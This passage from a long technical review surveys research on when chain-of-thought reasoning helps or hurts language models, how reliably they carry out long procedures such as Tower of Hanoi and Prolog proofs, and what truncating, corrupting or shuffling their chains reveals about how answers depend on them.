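One study used artificial grammars, sets of rules that generate meaningless words. The model saw 15 words from a grammar and had to decide whether a new word followed the same rules. The researchers had changed one letter in half of the new words to break the rules, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o classified 87.5% of the words correctly without a chain and 64.4% with one. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

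On a smaller sample, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o without a chain scored 94.0%. Liu and colleagues could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so the 36-point difference is between two different models. The drop in GPT-4o's own accuracy when it used a chain is better evidence of the chain's effect.

That drop is also evidence that the answers depended on the chain. If GPT-4o had settled on an answer before writing the chain, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. The chain was not necessary, since the model did better without it. A model can rely on a chain that lowers its accuracy, for example by stating a rule that fits most of the 15 words and then applying it to a word that breaks the rule.

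Chains also lowered accuracy for all six vision-language models that Liu and colleagues tested on recognizing faces, which are hard to describe in words. In another task, the models needed up to 331% more rounds with a chain than without one to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions.

On the other three tasks, chains generally helped models spot logical inconsistencies and choose between options with many features, but made little difference to questions about tilting glasses of water. Liu and colleagues had expected these tasks to suit models better than people. For example, people may choose badly because they can't keep many features in mind, but a model can reread the whole list.

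*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to tests of implicit bias, which measure how strongly a person or model associates social groups with traits. Such associations may come from the same kind of statistical learning as the grammars, so reasoning might weaken them too. The results support this explanation only within important limits.

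*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still bases its advice on when to use chains on studies like these two. More recent tests on models that can switch their reasoning on and off cover fewer types of task but also find uneven effects. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what other people know and believe. Models failed more often when they reasoned for longer, and they often started from one of the answer options and tried to justify it. Performance improved when the researchers limited the length of the reasoning or had the model reach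 a conclusion before comparing the options.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual letters, such as recognizing palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.819 with reasoning and 0.899 without it. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference. The paper also presents DeepSeek-R1-32B, which scored up to 99.8%, as a case where reasoning helps. But that model always reasons, so its scores can't be compared with scores without reasoning.

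Most of these letter tasks are easy to do in parallel, so a chain had little to add. SyntaxBench suggests that the chain also made the format of the answers less regular. If so, part of the loss comes from how the model writes its answer rather than from worse judgement. Kurtulush's results show how large such effects can be. An earlier version of that study had scoring problems, and once Kurtulush extracted the answers correctly, no significant harm remained on MMLU or the science questions. One loss remained on a set of programming problems, where Qwen 2.5 7B solved 74.4% when it wrote the code directly and 45.7% when it explained its approach first. Kurtulush has no explanation for this loss, and the 32B model gained 23.2 points from explaining first.

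A chain can also be too long. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with chain length, peaks and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses one explanation from earlier work, that each step can introduce an error. If each step is right 99% of the time and no later step corrects a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is error-free only 37% of the time. The same line of work found that the best length is shorter for more capable models, which would make sense if they can do more in each step. *The Deterministic Horizon* also cites a finding that incorrect responses contained 225% more tokens than correct ones, but this comparison cannot show that length caused the errors, because hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers.

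## Giving pretrained models long procedures to carry out

A transformer built as in the proofs can run a procedure for as long as a task requires, and the small networks trained on the five-cup game solved games of every length up to 128 moves. Researchers have also tested how far pretrained language models get through long procedures.

### One rule at a time

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked whether an existing model can act as a general-purpose computer. They used a Lag system, a classical model of computation that reads symbols from the front of a string, looks up a rule for them and appends the result to the end. They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They then prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules, without changing its weights.

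The simulation required an extended way of generating text, in which the model sees only a window that moves along the string and its output is added to the end. The model always wrote its most likely token, so if it applies a rule correctly once, it will do so every time. The simulation can then run for as long as the string has room to grow. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini conclude that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

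An ordinary pretrained model can therefore look up a rule and write down the result, which is part of what the constructions need. But it doesn't have to find the relevant symbols, because the moving window always contains them. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, each pass has to find the one relevant symbol somewhere in a long chain. A model that writes an ordinary chain also has to keep track of its position in a growing text and determine for itself what to write next.

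### What a small error rate does over many steps

If a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate how many steps a model can complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 690 at 99.9%, and 6,900 at 99.99%, even though the three models would look almost equally good on a single step.

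The formula describes a model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional random mistakes. Its accuracy should fall by the same factor with each extra step. At 99% accuracy per step, its first mistake should come at about the 100th step on average, whether the task has 1,000 steps or 10,000. Taking a majority vote over several attempts at each step should remove most of the mistakes, because they are random.

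A model that lacks the procedure, or has a flawed version of it, may fail within a few steps or always at the same steps. Voting will not help if most attempts contain the same mistake.

### The word problem in words

He and colleagues tested four Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the word problem of A5, the group of even shuffles of five cups. They presented the problem as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations, which had names such as "Upright-North". The prompt listed 4 to 16 rotations and stated where each one takes the object from every orientation, so each move required one lookup among 60 entries. The model had to name the final orientation.

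With four moves, the models got 12%, 29%, 45% and 62% right, from smallest to largest. The table shows how the largest model did as the sequences got longer. The third column gives the accuracy predicted by *p*ⁿ if the model's error rate per move is constant. Its 62% on four moves would then imply that *p*, its accuracy per move, is about 89%. The last two columns are for the groups that a single pass can handle in principle.

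| Moves | A5 | A5, constant error rate | Z60 | A4 × Z5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| 6 | 37% | 49% | 32% | 45% |
| 8 | 29% | 38% | 14% | 24% |
| 16 | 4% | 15% | 1% | 4% |

On sequences of more than eight moves, no model got more than 7.5% of the A5 questions right. Accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would explain, and the limit on chain length is a likely reason. He and colleagues cut off every chain at 2,048 tokens and found that a chain helped only when it was allowed at least 512. If four moves take about 512 tokens, 16 moves would take all 2,048, leaving none for checking. They present the decline as the result stated in their Depth theorem. But the construction needs only 12 tokens for 12 moves, so no theorem rules out success within the 2,048-token limit.

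The limit on a single pass can't be the reason these models failed when they answered without a chain, or with filler in its place. They got at most 3% of the A5 questions right, compared with 1.7% for guessing, which fits the predicted collapse to the ceiling. But they never got more than 4% on the other two groups either, where the ceiling is 100%. Four moves are also far too few to reach the limit of a large model's depth, since a four-layer network trained for the task can follow about 30 in one pass.

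He and colleagues expected erasing the chain to make almost no difference on the two easier groups, but they report a larger effect. Their prompt may have made the shortcuts hard to find. The orientations had the same names in all three versions and only the lookup tables differed, so the models were not told that one version was addition on a 60-position dial. With a chain, the models solved the three versions about equally often, which suggests that they went through the moves one by one in all three.

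Counting gave a similar result. At the longest length tested, Qwen3-32B counted marked items in a text correctly 97% of the time with its chain of thought and 17% with filler instead. Counting is possible in a single pass, but this model relied on its chain.

The experiment therefore shows that the models' answers depended on their chains, but not that the task required a chain. Even with a chain, the models carried out a simple procedure unreliably, though the test may have caused some of the errors. When asked whether a coin ends up turned over, Qwen3-32B scored 64% on questions with four steps and 91% on questions with sixteen. Accumulating errors would lower scores on the longer questions, so something else must have lowered the score on the short ones, perhaps the way the experiment forced the model to answer.

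### Puzzles that grow

Puzzles allow longer tests, because changing one number makes the solution longer while the rules stay the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.
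- In Checker Jumping, two groups of *N* checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. As the puzzles grew, each model's accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with eight. The chains of thought grew with the puzzles at first but became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini.

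Something about the larger puzzles made individual moves less reliable, since a constant error rate does not explain this collapse. Suppose "almost always" means that the model solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time. That implies about one error in 600 moves. At that rate, the model would still solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about two times in three. A constant rate also does not fit the positions of the first mistakes. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but went wrong before the 50th move with 12 disks.

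In River Crossing, Claude went wrong at about the fourth move of a puzzle that takes only 11. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 in about nine attempts out of ten, so Claude probably lacked a working procedure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics replied within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), largely written by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for *k* people can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, unless *k* is four or more. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs, but the experiment included puzzles with six or more.

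Lawsen also argued that long solutions might not fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks. He conceded that most models collapsed well below that size, and suggested that they chose to stop. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper to remove Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result survives, because the models already failed at eight or nine disks and at three pairs, which can be solved with a two-person boat. If the models decided to stop, that could explain why the chains shrank, but not the wrong moves early in the lists.

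They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Random choices between tokens are therefore not the main cause. Unreliable execution could still explain the collapse, since a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. So the models can write the procedure as a program, but in this test a computer carries it out, whereas in the expressivity constructions the transformer has to carry it out itself.

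Shojaee and colleagues did the opposite and put an algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. In both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this fits Lawsen's result, because a model gains little from being given an algorithm it can already produce. The difficulty must then lie mainly in carrying it out.

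The Checker Jumping test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm in the prompt tries every possible move from each position and backtracks from dead ends. The model therefore still had to search, and the search can take far more steps than the solution. A fair test would supply a strategy that determines each move.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, did this for both puzzles with newer reasoning models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2. In one condition they also called the model anew for each move. The model received the strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. This resembles the moving window that Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini used, because the model never has to track its place in a long text.

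In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. The *p*ⁿ calculation assumes errors like these. Even a 1% error rate would ruin a solution of 4,095 moves, but a majority vote on each move can remove most errors that are spread this evenly. Earlier work by Meyerson and colleagues, which Pushkin and Abbé call a major breakthrough on this puzzle, combined single-move calls with voting.

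In Checker Jumping, by contrast, both models made most moves almost without error but failed more than half the time on a few particular moves, o4-mini with 12 or more checkers a side and GPT-5.2 with 15. A puzzle with 13 checkers a side takes 195 moves. A model that always got 194 of them right and the other one wrong would average 99.5% accuracy per move. If errors at that rate were spread randomly across the moves, the model would solve the puzzle 37% of the time. Because it would always miss the same move, it would never solve the puzzle, and voting would select the same wrong move.

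Average accuracy can thus hide a flaw in the model's version of the procedure, even when the prompt states the procedure correctly. The difficult moves differed widely between models, so their difficulty does not come only from the puzzle itself.

Pushkin and Abbé reduced the problem by having the model look ahead. When repeated answers for a move disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, and they took a vote over the overlapping predictions. With 11 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 76% with ordinary voting to 100%, and with 13 a side it still solved 76% of puzzles. Writing several moves together seems to let a model detect that a wrong move causes problems later.

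### Errors that lead to more errors

In the constructions, an error in one token carries forward but does not make new errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this is true of pretrained models.

They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running sum. The models thus got the plan from the user's messages and the knowledge from the dictionary. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

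The accuracy of individual turns also fell over time. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history. They did worse the more errors the history contained, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

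Self-conditioning is hard to explain if the earlier answers serve only as stored state, because adding 40 to a wrong sum is no harder than adding 40 to the right one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model also uses its earlier text to predict what kind of text comes next, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. Conversely, Pushkin and Abbé found that when GPT-5.2 wrote several checker moves in a row, a correct first move made the later ones much more reliable.

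Qwen3 models that wrote a chain before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model to get answers right rather than to continue a text plausibly. Another is that the models started afresh each time, because the software removes earlier chains from the conversation and the new chains did not refer back to previous answers. The experiment doesn't test whether an error within a single chain makes further errors in that chain more likely.

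Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models they tested managed more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent and the models never corrected any, Gemini would have made a mistake about once in 540 steps and GPT-5 about once in 10,000. So in late 2025, at least one pretrained model could carry out a simple procedure for thousands of steps.

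The researchers see the models' failures without a chain as consistent with proofs that transformers need one for sequential tasks. But they acknowledge that this task is parallelizable in theory, since a network can look up all the words at once and add their numbers in a fixed number of layers. Like the Qwen3 models with the dial, these models relied on a chain for a task that does not strictly need one.

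### Long proofs

More recent models still fail when the steps are less uniform. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on facts and rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A rule might state that one relation holds whenever two others do. The model had to decide whether a given statement follows from the program. The researchers paired each program that had a provable statement with a version in which they had altered one necessary fact, so guessing would be right half the time.

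The proofs varied in depth, which is the length of the longest chain of rules from the statement down to a fact. All the models did almost perfectly on shallow proofs, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best and still scored 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22.

A proof of depth 22 can take far more than 22 steps, because most rules have several conditions, each with its own rules, so the proof branches. The median program grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, and a proof uses every rule and fact in the program. The deepest problems therefore probably take thousands of steps. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that these problems might also need more tokens than the limit of 64,000 that applied to most of the models. The limit would not explain failures at depth 10, where the median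 program has only about 2,500 tokens.

Part of the difficulty came from the length of the program. In a second experiment, the researchers asked about statements of different depths within the same programs of about 2,600 tokens. Four open models averaged 86% accuracy when the answer was a single fact and 68% at depth 10. In the original test, where shallow proofs came with short programs, the same models recognized single facts 99% of the time. So they made more mistakes even at finding one line when the program was longer. The constructions avoid this problem by assuming that attention can always pick out the right position.

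Beyond depth 10, several models also became increasingly likely to answer that the statement could not be proved. Many of these answers were right for the wrong reason. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 34 cases. In another 21, they attributed the failure to facts that the program did support. Random slips in a completed proof would not favour one answer so strongly, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models were effectively giving up.

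### How chain length grows with the problem

If a model carries out a procedure in its chain, the chain should grow with the number of steps. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) proposes a stronger rule, the token complexity hypothesis, under which each question has a minimum number of tokens for a given model. The model answers correctly if and only if its chain is longer than that minimum, however the prompt is worded. The researchers tested this with 31 different prompts for each question. Because the minimum depends on the model as well as the question, better training could lower it.

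*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives minimum chain-of-thought lengths from a simplified model of a transformer. For any cut in the text, the model can use everything after the cut when it writes a token, but only a fixed number of bits summarizing the text before the cut and a fixed number of individual tokens from that text. Under this restriction, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for the vote count, a version of the 3SUM problem from the filler experiments, and checking whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets.

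The proofs construct two inputs that have different answers but give the simplified model identical information at every step if its chain is too short. The model then writes the same chain for both inputs and gets one of them wrong. When the task is to follow a series of pointers from one place in the text to the next, the necessary chain length depends on the number of pointers rather than on the length of the whole input.

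These minimum lengths come from the restriction on information and do not hold for every transformer, because a real transformer can count votes in one pass. Parity is easy for the simplified model, because a single bit can summarize everything before the cut, but small transformers often fail to learn it. The restriction is best understood as a guess about how much information trained models can reliably move within one pass.

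The chain lengths that Tomlinson and colleagues measured fit the guess. GPT-5.2's chains grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were even longer, and performance dropped substantially when the researchers set the token limit too low. We would expect this if the models work through the input item by item. But chains also grew on the vote count, which doesn't need serial steps, so growth in length doesn't show whether a task needs them.

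Chains of thought stop growing once a task becomes too hard. In the puzzles, they shrank near the point of collapse. In the Prolog test, the reasoning stopped getting longer with depth in every model family except Qwen3.5, and the models in those families stopped early and answered anyway. The Qwen3.5 models kept writing more and often ran out of tokens before they answered. Among these models, only Qwen3.5 behaved somewhat like a machine running a fixed procedure, which continues until it finishes or runs out of room.

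## Truncating, corrupting and shuffling finished chains

Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain by editing a chain the model has written and then asking for the answer. They may cut off the end, insert a mistake, reword or reorder sentences, or erase the whole chain.

After editing a chain, an experimenter can either make the model answer at once or let it continue writing first. Forcing an immediate answer tests only how the model uses the text in its last few forward passes. A model that continues writing can also repair the damage, so the same edit may make the answer wrong in one experiment and have no effect in another.

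### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced edits that many later studies use. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains for each question and chose an option after each one. Most chains were three to six sentences long.

The first edit, early answering, cut each chain after every sentence in turn to test whether the model still chose the same option. For the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of the chain and answered. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer, the share of the population with at least four, is 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%,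 which was not one of the options. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

For each set of questions, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the share of the chain that came before the cut or the mistake. The scores in the table are the areas above these curves. A score of 0 means the edit never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

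| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
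| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. Answers depended on the chain more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA, even though it hardly raised accuracy there. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on its chain on tasks where it did badly without one.

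Their other two edits tested whether a chain might help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the chain with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, as in other early tests of filler. Rewording the beginning of the chain and letting the model write the rest left accuracy about the same. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, since a paraphrase that keeps only the meaning would destroy any such code in the part it rewords.

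Larger and more capable models depended less on their chains on most of the tasks, and models also depended less on them for easier addition problems. Both results make sense if a model relies less on written steps when it can solve the question in one pass. Lanham and colleagues treat an answer that stays the same after these edits as a sign of post-hoc rationalization, in which the chain justifies an answer the model had already settled on. However, a model that loses the last sentence of its chain may also reach the same answer by working out the missing step itself.

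Zaman and Srivastava (2025) later adjusted the filler test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replacing the whole chain with a single "...". They had found earlier that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. Most training text contains nothing like a long string of dots, so a model may answer badly for that reason alone.

### Erasing and shuffling chains on mathematics problems

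The chains in the 2023 experiments were only a few sentences long. He and colleagues made similar edits to much longer chains from four open reasoning models: Qwen3-32B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American contest. After each edit, the model had to answer immediately.

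Erasing the chain reduced accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Four ways of erasing the chain gave results within 11 points of each other, so the choice of filler mattered little. Without their chains, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

The loss on MATH-500 was about the same for models of all sizes. He and colleagues conclude that larger models solve more problems in one pass, but that no fewer problems need the chain. "Need" is too strong, because nobody knows how many of these problems a single pass could solve at best. The small networks that He and colleagues trained to add on a 60-position dial also failed completely when the chain was erased, although one pass can solve that task. The results do show that the models' answers depended heavily on the contents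 of their chains.

Given the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME 2024 problems. These figures are slightly below the shares of truncated chains that already contained the correct answer, which were 16%, 38% and 68%. Some of those chains may have contained the answer by coincidence, because every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and a long chain contains many numbers.

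So the model rarely seems to have completed the missing part of its reasoning in the final pass. The constructions predict this if the remaining steps are too long for one pass, but a model that only looked for a stated answer and reported it would produce the same figures.

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that a partial chain can be worse than none. They limited how many tokens a model could write, rather than editing finished chains. Limited to half its usual number of tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of AIME problems with a chain and 53% when prompted to answer without reasoning. Limited to a tenth, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with a chain and 67% without one. Grok 4.1 was an exception and still solved 83% with a tenth of its usual chain.

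Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain misleads the model, but some of the failures may be replies that reached the limit before giving an answer, which would also count as wrong. The scores without reasoning are surprisingly high for such hard problems. The models were only prompted not to reason, so they may have written some working anyway. In He and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B solved none of the AIME problems with an empty chain, so the first quarter of a chain did help it.

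Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model or problem set. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

The sentences were shuffled after the model had finished writing, so the result doesn't show whether their order mattered during writing. Suppose a model follows a long shell game swap by swap and ends with "So the ball is under cup 3." It needed each sentence to write the next. Once the last sentence exists, the final pass only has to find it, wherever it stands. The shuffle shows that the answer is easy to read from the finished chain. To find out whether order matters during writing, an experimenter would have to shuffle the first half of a chain and let the model write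 the second half.

He and colleagues attribute the damage from the token shuffle to the model having to put the tokens back in order, which they describe as serial work that the last pass cannot do. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle destroys information. If the chain contains 60 different numbers, and the words "the answer is" no longer appear next to any of them, even unlimited computation may not reveal which number was the model's answer. A model might still solve the problem from the question, but only as well as it could without a chain.

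The pattern was the same in 19 versions of Qwen3 models after further reinforcement learning. This training rewarded some versions for correct answers and others at random, so rewarding correct answers did not noticeably change how the answers depended on the chain.

### The last line of the chain

If the final pass relies mainly on a stated answer, corrupting different parts of a chain may only show where that answer is. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this using the worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24."

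Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by adding 1 to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. The model then had to answer from the altered solution. Garcia repeated the test after removing only the final answer line. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, which solved 6% of the problems without a worked solution.

| Corrupted part | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
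|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, only the last third of the chain seems to matter. Without that line, the loss from corrupting the last third falls from 76 points to 4, a 19-fold reduction, and the middle third matters most. The factor of 19 is a rough estimate, because it would be 38 if the remaining loss were 2 points and 13 if it were 6. Garcia's p-value of 0.022 is for whether the remaining loss is real, not for how precise the ratio is.

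Corrupting the first third does so little damage because the later steps still contain the correct results, and the latest result is enough to determine the answer, as in the five-cup construction.

To separate the effect of the steps from that of the answer line, Garcia next paired correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong answer line and measured how often the model gave the correct answer.

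| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line has the larger effect, but the smaller model also uses the steps. When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise that model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. Garcia compares the first two rows and concludes that the quality of the steps matters far less than the answer line, but a correct answer line leaves almost no room for the steps to help.

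Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 were much less likely to repeat a wrong answer placed after correct steps. The model repeated it 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. The largest version still solved 94% of the problems. It could solve 30% without a worked solution, so it must have got most of the rest from the steps. Size was not the only factor, since two other 14-billion-parameter models repeated the wrong answer more often than Qwen 2.5 did, Qwen3 14B 48% of the time and Phi-4 30%.

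When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it only 2% of the time. The effect also occurred when Qwen 2.5 3B read chains it had written itself. It occurred in a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training too, so Garcia rules out that training as the only cause.

Early steps can matter most when a chain doesn't state its answer. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions first assign the relevant quantities to named variables and never restate the result. Corrupting the first third of these solutions reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%. The first third contained values that the model could not get from the later steps.

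Garcia recommends three controls for experiments of this kind:

1. Ask the question without a chain. If the model does about as well, its resistance to edits says little about how it uses the chain.
2. Record where the chain contains the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Garcia also advises repeating the test without the answer line, although removing it can cause new problems. When Garcia replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5 7B put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence avoided the sign errors, but accuracy on the uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%. For this model, Garcia therefore relies mainly on 76 problems that it solved both with and without the line.

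The study was also limited to one method of corruption and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and most of the chains were short solutions not written by the models being tested. Frontier models may behave differently, especially since the effect almost disappeared in the largest model Garcia tested.

The early-answering test in the 2023 experiments has the same problem. The example chains that Lanham and colleagues print name the chosen option in the last sentence, so cutting that sentence removes the stated answer along with any reasoning. Their test with added mistakes is less vulnerable, because the model wrote a new ending after the mistake.

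### Models that repair their chains

When a model can continue writing after an edit, it often recovers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve, and on sets of science and logic questions. They cut each chain at one of five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact or replacing a step with a Wikipedia paragraph. The model then wrote eight continuations.

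In most cases, at least five of eight continuations were still correct for nearly all problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Early changes did more harm than late ones. The strongest models still solved more than 99% of problems after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

The models often reacted to a change with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not quite right." Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. A wrong step lengthened the chain by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, while text from Wikipedia lengthened it by at least 50%, and by more than 600% in two models.

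A model that ignored its chain could recover the right answer without writing anything more. If a model instead redoes the damaged step in writing, it may be doing serial work, and its final answer may depend on the new tokens rather than the old ones. The correct answer alone does not distinguish these cases.

The transformer constructed in the expressivity proofs never checks its earlier steps, so it would carry an inserted error through to the end. Trained reasoning models can check and repeat a step, but that doesn't mean the steps are unnecessary.

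Sinha and colleagues left open whether an error in a chain makes further errors in it more likely. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models usually responded to such an error by checking instead.

Paraphrasing had the most consistent harmful effect, even though von Recum and colleagues checked a sample of the reworded chains and found the meaning intact. The new text sounded more confident, and the models continued in that style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of their subsequent sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter, and accuracy fell.

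Lanham and colleagues found little effect from rewording, but their chat model wrote only a few sentences and probably did little checking. In the newer models, wording seems to affect the answer by influencing what kind of text the model writes next, so the tokens do more than store results.

Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the chain. QwQ-32B, a strong model, solved 97% of the problems when it continued chains whose first third came from the smallest model. The smallest model solved 67% when it continued from QwQ-32B's first third, only slightly more than the 65% it solved when it continued from its own.

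### Easy and hard questions

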